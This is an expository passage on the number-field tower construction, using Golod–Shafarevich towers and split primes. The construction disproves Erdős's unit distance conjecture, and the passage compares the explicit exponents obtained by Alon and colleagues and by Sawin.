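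In OpenAI's construction, the planar set lies in a disc of fixed radius R, which is 2 or 3.5 in the examples here, so the unit distance is not tiny compared with the width of the set, contrary to Cohen's suspicion. Cohen also asks whether cutting the set down to a smaller disc at the end could help. Cutting it to a smaller fixed radius would restrict only one of the f coordinates, which on average reduces the number of points by a factor that does not depend on f. Since the number of points grows exponentially with f, the exponent would stay the same.

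At degrees where the exponential growth becomes visible, the point sets are far too large to draw. Suppose the 14 smallest suitable primes, 5 to 113, all split completely in a field of degree f = 100 and root discriminant 100. Then the denominator D = Q² would have 47 digits, and the average number of points in a window with R = 3.5 would have more than 9000 digits.

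## The infinite tower of number fields

The construction needs a sequence of totally real fields L whose degrees grow without limit and whose root discriminants stay below a fixed bound. The same fixed primes, each congruent to 1 modulo 4, must also split completely in every field. Simple families fail at least one of these conditions. The fields Q(√5), Q(√5, √13), Q(√5, √13, √17), … are totally real, but each new prime ramifies, so the root discriminants √5, √65, √1105, … tend to infinity. The root discriminants of the fields of 2-power roots of unity, considered earlier, are also unbounded.

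OpenAI's proof takes its fields from a *tower*, an infinite chain of number fields, each containing the one before. Nobody has to compute these fields, because the proof only shows that a certain Galois group is infinite. It cites two theorems from the 1960s to show this, one about groups and one about number fields. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a formalisation of the disproof in Lean, takes only these two results from earlier work.

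### Unramified steps

Let F be a number field, M a larger one and [M:F] the degree of M over F. Their discriminants satisfy

|D_M| = |D_F|^[M:F] · N,

where N is a positive whole number that equals 1 exactly when no prime ideal of F ramifies in M. If N = 1, taking the root of order [M:Q] = [M:F]·[F:Q] on both sides shows that M and F have the same root discriminant. This is why Q(√−5) and Q(i, √5) have the same root discriminant in the earlier table.

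An infinite chain of unramified steps would therefore keep the root discriminant constant, but such a chain may not exist. An *automorphism* of M over F is a one-to-one map from M onto itself that preserves addition and multiplication and fixes every element of F. There are at most [M:F] automorphisms, and if there are exactly that many, M is a *Galois extension* of F and the automorphisms form its *Galois group*. The largest unramified Galois extension of F whose automorphisms all commute is the *Hilbert class field* of F, and its degree over F is the class number h(F).

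We can try to build a tower by repeatedly taking the Hilbert class field. Q(√−5) has class number 2, and its Hilbert class field is Q(i, √5). This field has class number 1, so the tower stops there. Philipp Furtwängler asked in 1925 whether every such tower stops. The question stayed open until 1964, when Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that some towers continue forever (Ershov, *Golod-Shafarevich groups*, 2012).

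### Galois groups of infinite extensions

For a fixed prime p, let F^∞ be the union of all finite unramified Galois extensions of F whose degree is a power of p. An automorphism of F^∞ over F consists of one automorphism over F of each of these extensions, or layers, that agree wherever one layer contains another. These automorphisms form the Galois group G of F^∞ over F. G is a *pro-p group*, which means that finite groups of p-power order, here the Galois groups of the layers, determine it completely.

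If G is infinite, there are layers of arbitrarily large degree, so we can obtain a tower without knowing any field in it beyond the first few.

Subgroups of G correspond to smaller extensions. If N is a closed normal subgroup, the elements of F^∞ that N leaves fixed form an extension of F with Galois group G/N. ("Closed" is a technical condition that makes N compatible with the finite layers.)

Two numbers help to decide whether G is infinite:

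- d(G) is the smallest number of *generators*, elements whose images generate the Galois group of every finite layer.
- r(G) is the smallest number of *relations*, equations between the generators from which all others follow.

The cyclic group of order 3 has one generator x and one relation x³ = 1. The product of two such groups has two generators and three relations, x³ = 1, y³ = 1 and xy = yx. A pro-p group with at least one generator and no relations is infinite.

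We can determine d(G) from the fields. The *Frattini subgroup* Φ(G) is the closed subgroup generated by all p-th powers and all commutators ghg⁻¹h⁻¹. The quotient G/Φ(G) is a product of d(G) cyclic groups of order p. It is the Galois group over F of a field E, the largest layer whose Galois group over F is a product of groups of order p, so E has degree p^d(G) over F. An element of Φ(G) can be dropped from any generating set, so making it trivial leaves d(G) unchanged.

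### The Golod–Shafarevich criterion

A finite pro-p group with more than one element satisfies

r(G) > d(G)²/4.

A pro-p group with d ≥ 1 generators and at most d²/4 relations is therefore infinite. Golod and Shafarevich first proved the slightly weaker inequality r > (d−1)²/4, and Ernest Vinberg and Peter Roquette improved it to r > d²/4.

We replace the group by an algebra, where we can count dimensions. We write each generator as x_i = 1 + u_i and calculate with sums and products of the u_i, taking coefficients modulo p and keeping track of the order of the factors. The relation x₁x₂ = x₂x₁ becomes u₁u₂ − u₂u₁ = 0, and for p = 3 the relation x₁³ = 1 becomes u₁³ = 0. If d is the smallest possible number of generators, no relation has a linear term, since we could otherwise use it to eliminate a generator. For a finite group, the dimension of the algebra is the number of elements of the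 group.

Suppose for simplicity that every relation contains only products of two variables. Let a_n be the dimension of the part of the algebra made from products of n variables. Every such product is a variable followed by a product of n − 1 variables, which gives d·a_(n−1) candidates. The new linear dependencies among them come from a relation followed by a product of n − 2 variables, and there are at most r·a_(n−2) of those. Hence

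a_n ≥ d·a_(n−1) − r·a_(n−2).

If r ≤ d²/4, the equation x² = dx − r has real solutions. Let λ be the largest. We have a₀ = 1 and a₁ = d ≥ λ. If a_(n−1) ≥ λ·a_(n−2), the inequality gives a_n ≥ (d − r/λ)·a_(n−1) = λ·a_(n−1). By induction, no a_n is zero, so the algebra has infinite dimension.

For d = 5 and r = 6, λ is 3, and the dimensions are at least 3^(n+1) − 2^(n+1), which gives 1, 5, 19, 65, 211 and so on. With one more relation, r = 7, the recurrence gives 1, 5, 18, 55, 149, 360, 757, 1265, 1026 and then −3725. A negative lower bound gives no information about a dimension, so the criterion does not determine whether the group is finite in this case.

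Ershov gives the proof for general relations, which may mix products of different lengths. A relation whose shortest terms have length k counts with weight z^k, and the group is infinite if

1 − dz + (the sum of the weights of all relations) ≤ 0

for some z between 0 and 1. If we know only that k is at least 2 for every relation, the left side is at most 1 − dz + rz². At z = 2/d this is 4r/d² − 1, which gives the condition r ≤ d²/4 when d is greater than 2.

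The factor 1/4 is the best possible because, according to Ershov, Wisliceny found finite p-groups with d generators and only about d²/4 + d/2 relations. *A Golod-Shafarevich Equality and p-Tower Groups* (2010) notes that every technique then known for proving such a tower infinite used some form of the Golod–Shafarevich inequality.

### A cubic field with an infinite tower

To apply the criterion, we need a field with many generators and few relations. Shafarevich proved in 1963 that for unramified towers the difference r(G) − d(G) is bounded in terms of the number of real embeddings and conjugate pairs of complex ones. For p = 3 and a totally real cubic field, the case in OpenAI's proof, the bound is

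r(G) ≤ d(G) + 2.

The criterion requires d + 2 ≤ d²/4, which holds for every d ≥ 6. OpenAI's paper uses an unspecified constant in place of the 2 on the left. The remaining step is to find a cubic field with enough independent unramified extensions of degree 3.

OpenAI's model constructs one from ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 3, such as 7, 13 and 19.

1. For each of these primes, say s, the field generated by an s-th root of unity contains exactly one cubic field. This field is totally real and Galois over Q, and only s ramifies in it. For s = 7 it is the field generated by 2cos(2π/7), a root of x³ + x² − 2x − 1.
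2. The ℓ cubic fields together generate a totally real field M of degree 3^ℓ. Its Galois group over Q is a product of ℓ cyclic groups of order 3.
3. M also contains cubic fields in which all ℓ primes ramify at once. Let F be one of them.
4. Every one of the ℓ primes becomes the cube of an ideal in F. In M its prime factors also occur with exponent exactly 3, so no further ramification can take place between F and M. Hence M is unramified over F, with a product of ℓ − 1 cyclic groups of order 3 as its Galois group.

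Therefore d(G) ≥ ℓ − 1. One can check the last step by comparing discriminants. If m is the product of the ℓ primes, then |D_F| = m² and |D_M| = m^(2·3^(ℓ−1)), which is |D_F| raised to the power [M:F]. For the primes 7 and 13, F has discriminant 91² = 8281 and the degree-9 field M has discriminant 91⁶ = 8281³.

The seven primes 7, 13, 19, 31, 37, 43 and 61 are enough for an infinite tower, because they make d(G) at least 6 and so G is infinite. Every field in the tower has the same root discriminant as F, which is m^(2/3), or about 3.0 million. The fields also remain totally real. If a real embedding became complex in some layer, complex conjugation would give an element of order 2 in that layer's Galois group, but a group whose order is a power of 3 has no such element.

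The argument so far is standard. Ershov describes the same base field, with an arbitrary prime p in place of 3, as an example that settles Furtwängler's question. But the argument does not yet guarantee that a chosen prime splits completely in every layer.

### Making chosen primes split

Let P be a prime ideal of F that does not ramify in a finite Galois extension M, and let P′ be a prime ideal of M above it. The *Frobenius element* of P is the automorphism of M over F that raises remainders modulo P′ to the power N(P), the norm of P. In Q(i), for instance, 3 stays prime, and (a+bi)³ leaves the same remainder as a − bi modulo 3, so the Frobenius element of 3 is complex conjugation. The prime 5 splits, and (a+bi)⁵ leaves the same remainder as a + bi modulo 5, so the Frobenius element of 5 is the identity.

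P splits completely in M exactly when its Frobenius element is the identity. Choosing a different P′ can replace the Frobenius element with a conjugate, but does not affect whether it is the identity. In a tower, the Frobenius elements of the finite layers fit together to form an element of G.

To make P split completely, we pass from G to G/N, where N is the smallest closed normal subgroup that contains the Frobenius element of P. In terms of fields, this keeps only the part of the tower in which P splits completely. That part might be finite, but we can estimate its size by counting generators and relations. Setting an element equal to 1 adds at most one relation, and if the element belongs to Φ(G), the number of generators doesn't change.

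By Nikolai Chebotarev's density theorem, a proportion 1/N of all primes split completely in a Galois extension of Q of degree N. OpenAI's proof finds suitable primes by applying the theorem to E(i), where E is the field that corresponds to G/Φ(G). A prime q that splits completely in E(i) has all the required properties. It leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 because it splits in Q(i), it splits into three prime ideals in F, and the Frobenius elements of these ideals belong to Φ(G) because they act trivially on E.

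The construction uses t primes of this kind, where t is d²/100 rounded down. Above them lie 3t prime ideals of F. Setting their Frobenius elements equal to 1 gives a quotient group with d generators and at most d + 2 + 3t relations. The table compares this bound on the number of relations with the limit in the criterion.

| Generators d | Split primes t | Relations at most | d²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
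| 10 | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| 20 | 4 | 34 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 127 | 625 |
| 100 | 100 | 402 | 2500 |

The quotient is infinite in every row, and the factor 1/100 leaves a wide margin. For d = 100, we could make as many as 799 primes split.

An infinite pro-3 group has a descending chain of normal subgroups of finite index whose indices tend to infinity, so the corresponding fields F = F₀ ⊂ F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … have unbounded degree. The Frobenius elements of the chosen prime ideals of F are trivial in the quotient group, so these ideals split completely in every F_j. Each q splits completely in F into three of these ideals, and therefore splits completely in every F_j.

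### Enough split primes for the class number

The construction must also keep log H below t log 2, where H^f bounds the class number of K. Using more ramified primes increases both t and H.

The root discriminant of F is m^(2/3), and log m grows like ℓ log ℓ because m is the product of the first ℓ suitable primes. Adding i at most doubles the root discriminant, so log H also grows at most like ℓ log ℓ. The number of split primes, t, can grow like ℓ², because the criterion allows a number of relations proportional to the square of the number of generators. So t log 2 exceeds log H once ℓ is large enough. ℓ and the split primes then stay fixed, and only the level in the tower changes.

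The construction needs about ℓ = 1800 ramified primes and more than 32,000 split primes if t = ⌊(ℓ−1)²/100⌋, as in OpenAI's edited manuscript, and H = (πA/3)², the bound from the section on split primes. The field E(i) then has degree at least 2·3^ℓ over Q, so at most about one prime in 10^859 splits completely in it. The product Q of the chosen split primes is therefore enormous, and its square is the common denominator of the unit vectors. Using as many split primes as the criterion allows would reduce the number of ramified primes to roughly 160.

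### The 2-power tower with 101

Alon and colleagues use 2-power extensions instead. Victor Wang suggested this change, according to *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. Their tower starts at Q and allows some ramification. Let T = {3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17}, and let G now be the Galois group of the union of all totally real Galois extensions of Q that have 2-power degree and ramify only at primes in T.

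This changes how we bound the root discriminant. When an odd prime s ramifies in a Galois extension of 2-power degree, it contributes a factor s^(1−1/e) to the root discriminant, where e is the exponent with which its prime factors occur. The exponent e may grow along the tower, but the factor always stays below s. The root discriminants of all these fields are therefore less than

3·5·7·11·13·17 = 255,255.

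With i added, this gives the bound of 510,510 mentioned earlier.

We can find d(G) by counting real quadratic fields. If only primes in T ramify in Q(√D), then D is a product of different primes in T, and it must leave remainder 1 on division by 4, since otherwise 2 would ramify as well. This happens exactly when D contains an even number of the primes 3, 7 and 11. Half of the 64 possible products qualify. They include the empty product 1 and give 31 quadratic fields, all inside

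L_T = Q(√5, √13, √17, √21, √33).

This field has degree 32 = 2⁵, so d(G) = 5. Its root discriminant is √255,255, about 505. Since r(G) ≤ d(G) for this group, there are at most five relations.

The prime 101 splits completely in L_T(i), because −1 and the five numbers under the square roots are all squares modulo 101:

10² = 100 = 101 − 1
45² = 2025 = 20·101 + 5
35² = 1225 = 12·101 + 13
44² = 1936 = 19·101 + 17
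18² = 324 = 3·101 + 21
29² = 841 = 8·101 + 33

It is the smallest prime outside T with this property. Its Frobenius element belongs to Φ(G), so making it trivial keeps d at 5 and raises the bound on r from 5 to 6. Since

6 ≤ 25/4 = 6.25,

the quotient is infinite. The corresponding tower consists of totally real fields in which 101 splits completely, with root discriminants below 255,255. A single split prime is enough for the construction if we use high powers of the prime ideals above it, as explained earlier.

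The choice of prime matters. For example, 29 also leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, but 17 is not a square modulo 29, so the Frobenius element of 29 lies outside Φ(G). Making that element trivial would remove a generator, leaving four generators and up to five relations. With four generators, the criterion allows at most four relations, so it would no longer prove that the group is infinite.

With more ramified primes, more primes can split. If T contains a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, then d is one less than the number of primes in T, and the criterion allows up to d²/4 − d split primes. That means 1 split prime for d = 5, 3 for d = 6, 15 for d = 10 and 80 for d = 20. The 58 odd primes from 3 to 277 allow 755 split primes, which is just enough to outweigh the class number if we use each split prime only once, as OpenAI's proof does.

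The model's answer used 3-power extensions to avoid "dyadic infinite-prime issues". A real field can become complex in a 2-power extension, so the definition of the group has to require that all fields are totally real. Alon and colleagues still find the 2-power version slightly simpler to write down.

### Infinitely many split primes

So far each split prime has added one relation of weight z², so the limit d²/4 has restricted the number of split primes. But a relation that begins with products of k variables has weight only z^k. If the Frobenius elements give relations with k = 5, 6, 7 and so on, the sum of the weights is finite, and infinitely many primes can split completely.

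Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna (2019) used this in *Cutting towers of number fields* to answer Yasutaka Ihara's question of whether infinitely many primes can split completely in an infinite unramified extension. They substitute x_i = 1 + u_i and define the *depth* of an element of G as the largest k for which we can write the element as 1 plus terms that are products of at least k variables. The elements of depth k or more form a normal subgroup of finite index. This subgroup corresponds to a finite layer of the tower, and a prime that splits completely in that layer has a Frobenius element of depth at least k. By Chebotarev's theorem, infinitely many such primes exist for every k.

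We can try this with the tower for 101, where d = 5 and r is at most 6. At z = 0.4, the expression in the criterion is at most

1 − 5·0.4 + 6·0.4² = −0.04.

Another relation of depth 2 would add 0.16, which is too much. Instead, choose primes q₁, q₂, q₃, … whose Frobenius elements have depth at least 5, 6, 7 and so on. Together they add at most

0.4⁵ + 0.4⁶ + 0.4⁷ + … = 0.4⁵/0.6 ≈ 0.017.

The total is still negative, so the group stays infinite after we make all these Frobenius elements trivial. The ramified primes haven't changed, so the root discriminants stay below 255,255. Alon and colleagues add that the new primes can all leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 if we include i in the layer to which we apply Chebotarev's theorem.

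This removes the need to balance t against ℓ. With root discriminant at most 510,510 after adding i, H is about 2.9·10^11, and 39 split primes are enough even if we use each only once. Alon and colleagues call OpenAI's original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in this respect. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (Pohoata, 2026) uses the same freedom for a different problem, which also requires many split primes after the root discriminant is fixed.

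We can also choose some of the split primes in advance. Hamza and Maire (2020), in *A note on asymptotically good extensions*, proved that any finite set of primes can be among the infinitely many that split completely, if suitable other primes are allowed to ramify. Their theorem covers 3-power extensions of Q, which are automatically totally real.

Depth also helps to reduce root discriminants. In one example, Hajir and colleagues start with a totally real field of degree 12 and allow one prime ideal of norm 13 to ramify. The group has 9 generators and at most 20 relations. They then make the square of the element responsible for the ramification trivial, which limits the ramification exponent to 2. This adds a relation of depth at least 4. Since

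1 − 9z + 20z² + z⁴

is negative at z = 0.22, the tower remains infinite. Its root discriminants stay below 857.57, which was a record for totally real fields when the paper appeared. Assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, no infinite sequence of totally real fields can have a bound below about 215.33. These bounds apply to towers without any condition on split primes.

Bounded root discriminants limit how many small primes can split completely in an infinite tower. Ihara proved that in an infinite unramified tower, the sum of log N(P)/N(P) over the prime ideals P of the base field that split completely is finite. Hamza and Maire note that the same holds whenever the root discriminants are bounded. The sum of (log q)/q over all primes q is infinite, so the primes that split completely must be much sparser than the primes as a whole. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, Hajir and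 colleagues show that the number of completely split primes with norm up to X is at most a constant times √X·log X.

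## Why the count beats every square grid

The split primes provide at least e^(γf) norm-one elements with a common denominator D, where γ = t·log 2 − log H. A window of radius R keeps a fraction ρ^f of these steps and holds at most (4RD)^(2f) points. All three estimates are exponential in the degree f, so the exponent gain depends on their relative rates. The gain is positive whenever γ is positive.

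### Quadratic gain against nearly linear cost

Both terms of γ depend on ℓ, the number of primes that ramify in the cubic field at the bottom of OpenAI's tower. OpenAI chose t = ⌊(ℓ−1)²/100⌋ split primes, so t·log 2 grows like ℓ². With H = (πA/3)², log H is close to (4/3)·log m, where m is the product of the ramified primes. Thus log H grows only like ℓ·log ℓ.

The table uses the first ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 3. Its last three columns are rounded estimates.

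| Ramified primes ℓ | Split primes t | t·log 2 | log H | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 68 | 803 | −735 |
| 1000 | 9980 | 6900 | 11,500 | −4600 |
| 2000 | 39,960 | 27,700 | 25,100 | 2600 |
| 4000 | 159,920 | 110,800 | 54,300 | 56,500 |

Going from 2000 to 4000 ramified primes quadruples t·log 2 and slightly more than doubles log H. At about ℓ = 930, an additional ramified prime allows about 19 more split primes, which add 12.9 to t·log 2, and it adds about the same amount to log H. Beyond that point, each additional ramified prime adds more to t·log 2 than to log H. The total becomes positive only near ℓ = 1800 because the surplus from later primes must first offset the deficit from earlier ones.

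This version of the proof depends on the square in the Golod–Shafarevich criterion. If t could grow only in proportion to ℓ, the extra factor of log ℓ in the loss term would make γ negative for all large ℓ.

### From γ to δ

Once γ is positive, ℓ stays fixed and only f grows. We choose R so that log ρ > −γ/2 and set B = 2·log(4RD). The gain in the exponent then follows in four steps.

1. Some shift of the lattice gives a planar set P of n points with ν(P) ≥ ½·n·e^(γf/2), where ν(P) is the number of unit distance pairs in P.
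2. The packing bound is n ≤ e^(Bf), so f ≥ (log n)/B.
3. Substituting this into the first inequality gives ν(P) ≥ ½·n^(1+γ/(2B)).
4. Put δ = γ/(4B). When n ≥ 2^(1/δ), the factor n^δ is at least 2 and cancels the ½. This leaves ν(P) ≥ n^(1+δ).

The proof needs an upper bound on n because the same number of neighbours per point is a larger power of n when n is smaller. If R grew in proportion to f, to keep half of all steps, log n could be as large as about 2f·log f. The e^(γf) steps would then guarantee only about n^(γ/(2 log log n)) neighbours per point. This extra exponent tends to zero at the same rate as Erdős's, although we could make the constant γ/2 as large as we like by increasing ℓ. Such a construction would refute the strong form of the conjecture but not the weak one, so the proof keeps R fixed to stop the exponent from tending to zero.

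The 4 in γ/(4B) is larger than necessary. One factor of 2 allows for the loss at the edges of the window, and the other cancels the ½. If D is very large, a larger fixed R brings ρ close to 1 and hardly changes B, so the same elements give a gain close to γ/B.

### Primes first, then the window, then the degree

The proof makes its choices in an order that keeps δ independent of f:

- The number ℓ comes first. It determines the base field, the class number bound H and the number t of split primes, and therefore γ.
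- Chebotarev's theorem then supplies the t split primes. Their product Q gives the denominator D = Q².
- The radius R depends only on γ. Together with D it determines B and δ.
- The degree f goes to infinity last, along a tower in which all of these numbers stay the same.

Each split prime adds log 2 to γ regardless of its size. The size directly affects only D, which in turn affects B, so very large split primes make δ small but never zero. If the primes had to change from one level of the tower to the next, B could grow with f and the exponent gain could tend to 0.

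This is also why the first proof gives no value for δ. Chebotarev's theorem, in the form OpenAI uses, guarantees infinitely many suitable primes but doesn't bound the smallest. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* notes that one could make this δ explicit, but it would probably be very small.

We can get a rough, unproved estimate of δ by assuming that the primes appear about as early as their density suggests. If ℓ = 4000 and the field E(i), in which the primes must split, has the smallest possible degree, 2·3^4000, then the 159,920 split primes would have about 1900 digits each, B would be about 2.8·10^9, and δ would be about 5·10^(−6).

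### The cost of more neighbours

In the square grid, doubling the number of steps requires a new prime p and about p times as many points, and each new prime is larger than the last. The tower uses the same primes at every degree. Raising the degree by 1 multiplies the guaranteed number of neighbours by e^(γ/2) and the bound on the number of points by e^B, whatever the degree already is.

Tripling f cubes both bounds, e^(γf/2) and e^(Bf), so the ratio of their logarithms stays the same. In the square grid, tripling the number of primes also cubes the factor 2^t, but it more than cubes k, the squared length of the steps before rescaling, because the new primes are larger than the old ones. The number of points has to grow at least in proportion to k.

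| Primes in k | Largest prime | 2^t | k | log(2^t)/log k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 1105 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 73 | 512 | 1.1·10^13 | 0.21 |
| 27 | 277 | 1.3·10^8 | 1.2·10^53 | 0.15 |
| 81 | 1009 | 2.4·10^24 | 7·10^202 | 0.12 |

The last column tends to 0. The corresponding number for the tower starts far lower but does not fall. Multiplying the number of points by about 2^(1/(2δ)) is enough to double the guaranteed number of neighbours in the tower. With the rough value δ = 5·10^(−6), this factor has about 30,000 digits. Another doubling therefore takes a smaller factor in the grid until the grid's next prime also has about 30,000 digits. The grid reaches primes of size p only when log n is about p/2, so by then the number of digits of n is itself a number with about 30,000 digits.

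The constant loss is easiest to see in a variant from *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (Lee, Pohoata and Zhu, 2026). It uses points (x, y) whose coordinates are integers of a totally real field L, and counts pairs whose squared distance is divisible by Q. Modulo each prime ideal above Q, −1 is a square, so x² + y² factors into two linear expressions. This makes divisibility by Q about 2^(tf) times as common as otherwise expected. A bounded region contains a limited number of multiples of Q, so by the pigeonhole principle some squared distance occurs very often.

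With enough split primes, one distance occurs for at least 2^f·n ordered pairs, while n stays below (10Q)^(4f). Raising the degree f by one doubles the factor 2^f and multiplies the bound on n by the fixed number (10Q)^4. The argument does not use the class group. In a tower with the ramified primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, the condition given by Lee and colleagues requires 25 split primes, while the class number argument required 39 when it used each prime once.

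### Both forms of the conjecture

To refute the strong form, we have to defeat every constant C. Given C, go far enough up the tower that log log n > C/δ. Then C/log log n is smaller than δ, and

ν(n) ≥ n^(1+δ) > n^(1+C/log log n).

This happens for arbitrarily large n, so no C works. The weak form also fails, because it would require ν(n) ≤ n^(1+δ/2) for all large n when ε = δ/2.

A construction can refute the strong form of the conjecture without refuting the weak form if its gain in the exponent tends to 0 slowly enough. The fields generated by i and the square roots of g primes have degree 2^(g+1), so log log n grows in proportion to g, while the number of split primes t has to be somewhat larger than g. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* gives an extra exponent of order 1/log t for these fields, which is a constant times 1/log log log n. This tends to 0, but it eventually exceeds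 C/log log n for every constant C.

### Sets in which every point has many equidistant neighbours

The same count also disproves the related conjecture about equidistant neighbours. OpenAI's reference list attributes the conjecture to Paul Erdős and Peter Fishburn, but Morrison's formal statement attributes it to Erdős and Falconer.

The question is older than their joint paper. In *On Some Problems of Elementary and Combinatorial Geometry* (1975), Erdős observed that every point in a grid can have n^(c/log log n) others at the same distance from it, and he called it "not impossible" that this is essentially the best possible. The distance may differ from one point to the next, but circles around different centres still meet in at most two points, so the counting argument for unit circles gives an upper bound of order √n here as well. In 1994 he offered a prize for better estimates in *Equidistant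 points in the plane*.

Erdős and Fishburn studied the smallest cases in *Minimum planar sets with maximum equidistance counts* (1997). Let g(k) be the smallest number of points in a planar set where each point has k others equidistant from it. An equilateral triangle gives g(2) = 3, and they proved that g(3) = 6, g(4) = 8 and g(5) ≤ 16. These values give little information about how g(k) grows.

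OpenAI's sets show that g(k) can be bounded by a fixed power of k for arbitrarily large k. If a set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distance pairs, its points have at least 2n^δ neighbours on average. As before, repeatedly discarding points with fewer than half this average leaves a set in which every point has at least n^δ neighbours, all at distance 1.

Suppose n′ points remain. Since n′ ≤ n, each has at least (n′)^δ neighbours. n′ also exceeds n^δ, so it tends to infinity along the tower. Hence g(k) ≤ k^(1/δ) for infinitely many k, whereas under the conjecture g(k) would outgrow every fixed power of k.

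The same deletion argument shows that the conjecture about equidistant neighbours implies the weak form of the unit distance conjecture, so disproving the weak form also refuted the conjecture about equidistant neighbours.

### The first explicit exponent

Alon and colleagues obtained the exponent 1 + 6.24·10^(−38) from the 2-power tower in which 101 splits completely. The table *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists this as the first explicit value above 1.

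Their root discriminants are at most r = 510,510, and the common denominator is D = 101^(2k). With R = 2, their set has at most (36D²)^f points and at least

(36D²·(k+1)/W)^f, where W = 18r³/π,

ordered pairs at distance 1. Taking logarithms gives

exponent gain = log((k+1)/W) / (log 36 + 4k·log 101).

A larger R would add the same amount to the logarithms of both bounds, leaving the numerator unchanged and increasing the denominator. The best choice is therefore R = 2, the smallest value the lemma allows.

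The gain is positive as soon as k + 1 exceeds W. Alon and colleagues take the first whole number that does:

W ≈ 762,316,628,416,213,961.33
k + 1 = 762,316,628,416,213,962

The two numbers differ by about 0.67, so the numerator is only 8.78·10^(−19). The denominator is about 1.41·10^19, and the quotient is 6.24·10^(−38).

The gain is so small largely because k + 1 barely exceeds W. If x = (k+1)/W, the gain is very nearly (log x)/x divided by 4W·log 101. The function (log x)/x is 0 at x = 1 and has its maximum, 1/e, at x = e. The paper gives only the first value in the table below, and the others are new calculations from the same formula.

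| k + 1 | Exponent gain |
|---|---|
| Least admissible value | 6.24·10^(−38) |
| Next whole number | 1.56·10^(−37) |
| 1.01·W | 7.0·10^(−22) |
| 2·W | 2.46·10^(−20) |
| e·W, rounded to a whole number | 2.61·10^(−20) |
| 10·W | 1.64·10^(−20) |

Increasing the power by 1 more than doubles the gain, and making the power about e times larger multiplies the gain by about 4·10^17. Alon and colleagues did not need to increase the power, because any k + 1 above W is enough to prove the theorem.

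The best value from this formula, 2.61·10^(−20), is still tiny because using a higher power of one prime is an inefficient way to get more steps. The number of choices at each pair of prime ideals grows in proportion to k, while the denominator grows exponentially in k. The gain therefore depends heavily on how large k must be.

OpenAI's way of choosing the shift, in which the cell volume cancels, lowers this threshold from 18r³/π to about r². A large fixed R makes the loss at the edges negligible, and log R is insignificant beside log D. With the same fields, the same prime and the same class number bound, the best gain becomes

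1/(4e·r²·log 101) ≈ 7.6·10^(−14),

about three million times the best value from the first formula. This figure is also a new calculation.

Even this gain exceeds the grid's extra exponent, log 2/log log n, only when log log n is above about 9·10^12. With the published value, 6.24·10^(−38), log log n would have to be above about 1.1·10^37.

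## Larger explicit exponents and the ceiling of the method

Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* sharpens nearly every step of OpenAI's argument and reaches a much larger exponent than the first explicit one:

ν(n) ≥ n^1.014114/C for arbitrarily large n,

where the constant C does not depend on n.

The gain δ is the neighbour rate divided by the size rate, and neither rate depends on the degree f. The neighbour rate is the logarithm of the guaranteed average number of neighbours divided by 2f, ignoring constant factors. The size rate is the logarithm of the bound on the number of points, also divided by 2f. Sawin's neighbour rate of 3.8822 and size rate of 275.055 give δ = 0.014114.

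### Sawin's changes to the proof

Sawin's first change is to use a sparser lattice. Controlling the units already reduces OpenAI's common denominator from Q² to Q, where Q is the product of the split primes, but O_K divided by Q still contains many more points than necessary. The steps all lie in a single *fractional ideal*, which is an ideal of O_K multiplied by an element of K. Sawin uses this fractional ideal as the lattice, which has Q^f times fewer points per unit volume than O_K divided by Q. We reduced the density in the same way earlier by dividing the integers of Q(√2, i) by √17 instead of 17.

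Together with the control of the units, this reduces the primes' contribution to the size rate from 2·log Q to ½·log Q. Sawin's final data would give a gain below 0.004 with OpenAI's denominator.

The second change makes the pigeonhole argument less wasteful. All the ideals J in that argument have the same product J·c(J), so the ratio of any two of them has trivial norm in L. Such ratios fall into at most 2·h(K)/h(L) ideal classes. Stéphane Louboutin proved in 2000 that the relative class number h(K)/h(L) is at most

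8λ²·(√λ·log λ·e/(4π))^f, where λ = (|D_K|/|D_L|)^(1/f).

In Sawin's fields, λ equals the root discriminant A of K. The earlier bound for the full class number, (πA/3)^(2f), grows like A^(2f), while Louboutin's grows like A^(f/2), apart from the logarithm. For Sawin's data, A is about 1.6·10^8, and using Louboutin's bound reduces the loss in the neighbour rate from 18.9 to 5.4. The split primes contribute only 9.7, so the neighbour rate would be negative with the earlier bound.

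Like Alon and colleagues, Sawin uses high powers of the primes, but spreads them over 22 primes. If each prime occurred only once, together they would contribute 2.9 to the neighbour rate instead of 9.7, which is less than the total loss of 5.8.

Sawin also drops the requirement that the primes split completely in L. A prime ideal above p has norm p^g, where g is its *inertia degree*. Complete splitting requires g = 1, but Sawin also allows g = 2. An unramified prime p then has half as many prime ideals above it, each of norm p², so it gives half the gain for the same number of points. But very small primes become available. In a field that contains the square roots of 13 primes, only one prime in 8192 splits completely, and the smallest is likely to be large. The prime 2 with inertia degree 2 is much more efficient than 101 with complete splitting. At the first power, the ratio of gain to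 size is 0.5 for 2 and 0.15 for 101.

Allowing inertia degree 2 also makes the Golod–Shafarevich criterion easier to apply. In the tower of Alon and colleagues, setting the Frobenius element of 29 equal to 1 would have removed a generator. Sawin sets only the square of a Frobenius element equal to 1 where necessary. A square always belongs to the Frattini subgroup, so this adds one relation without changing the number of generators. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had used this technique before.

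The prime ideals of L above p must still split in K = L(i). If p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, this happens automatically. For other odd primes, it happens if the inertia degree is 2. For example, the prime 3 is useless in Erdős's grid because −1 is not a square modulo 3. But 3 stays prime in Q(√5), and the integers of Q(√5) modulo 3 form a field with nine elements, in which −1 is a square. So if L contains √5, the prime ideals of L above 3 split in K.

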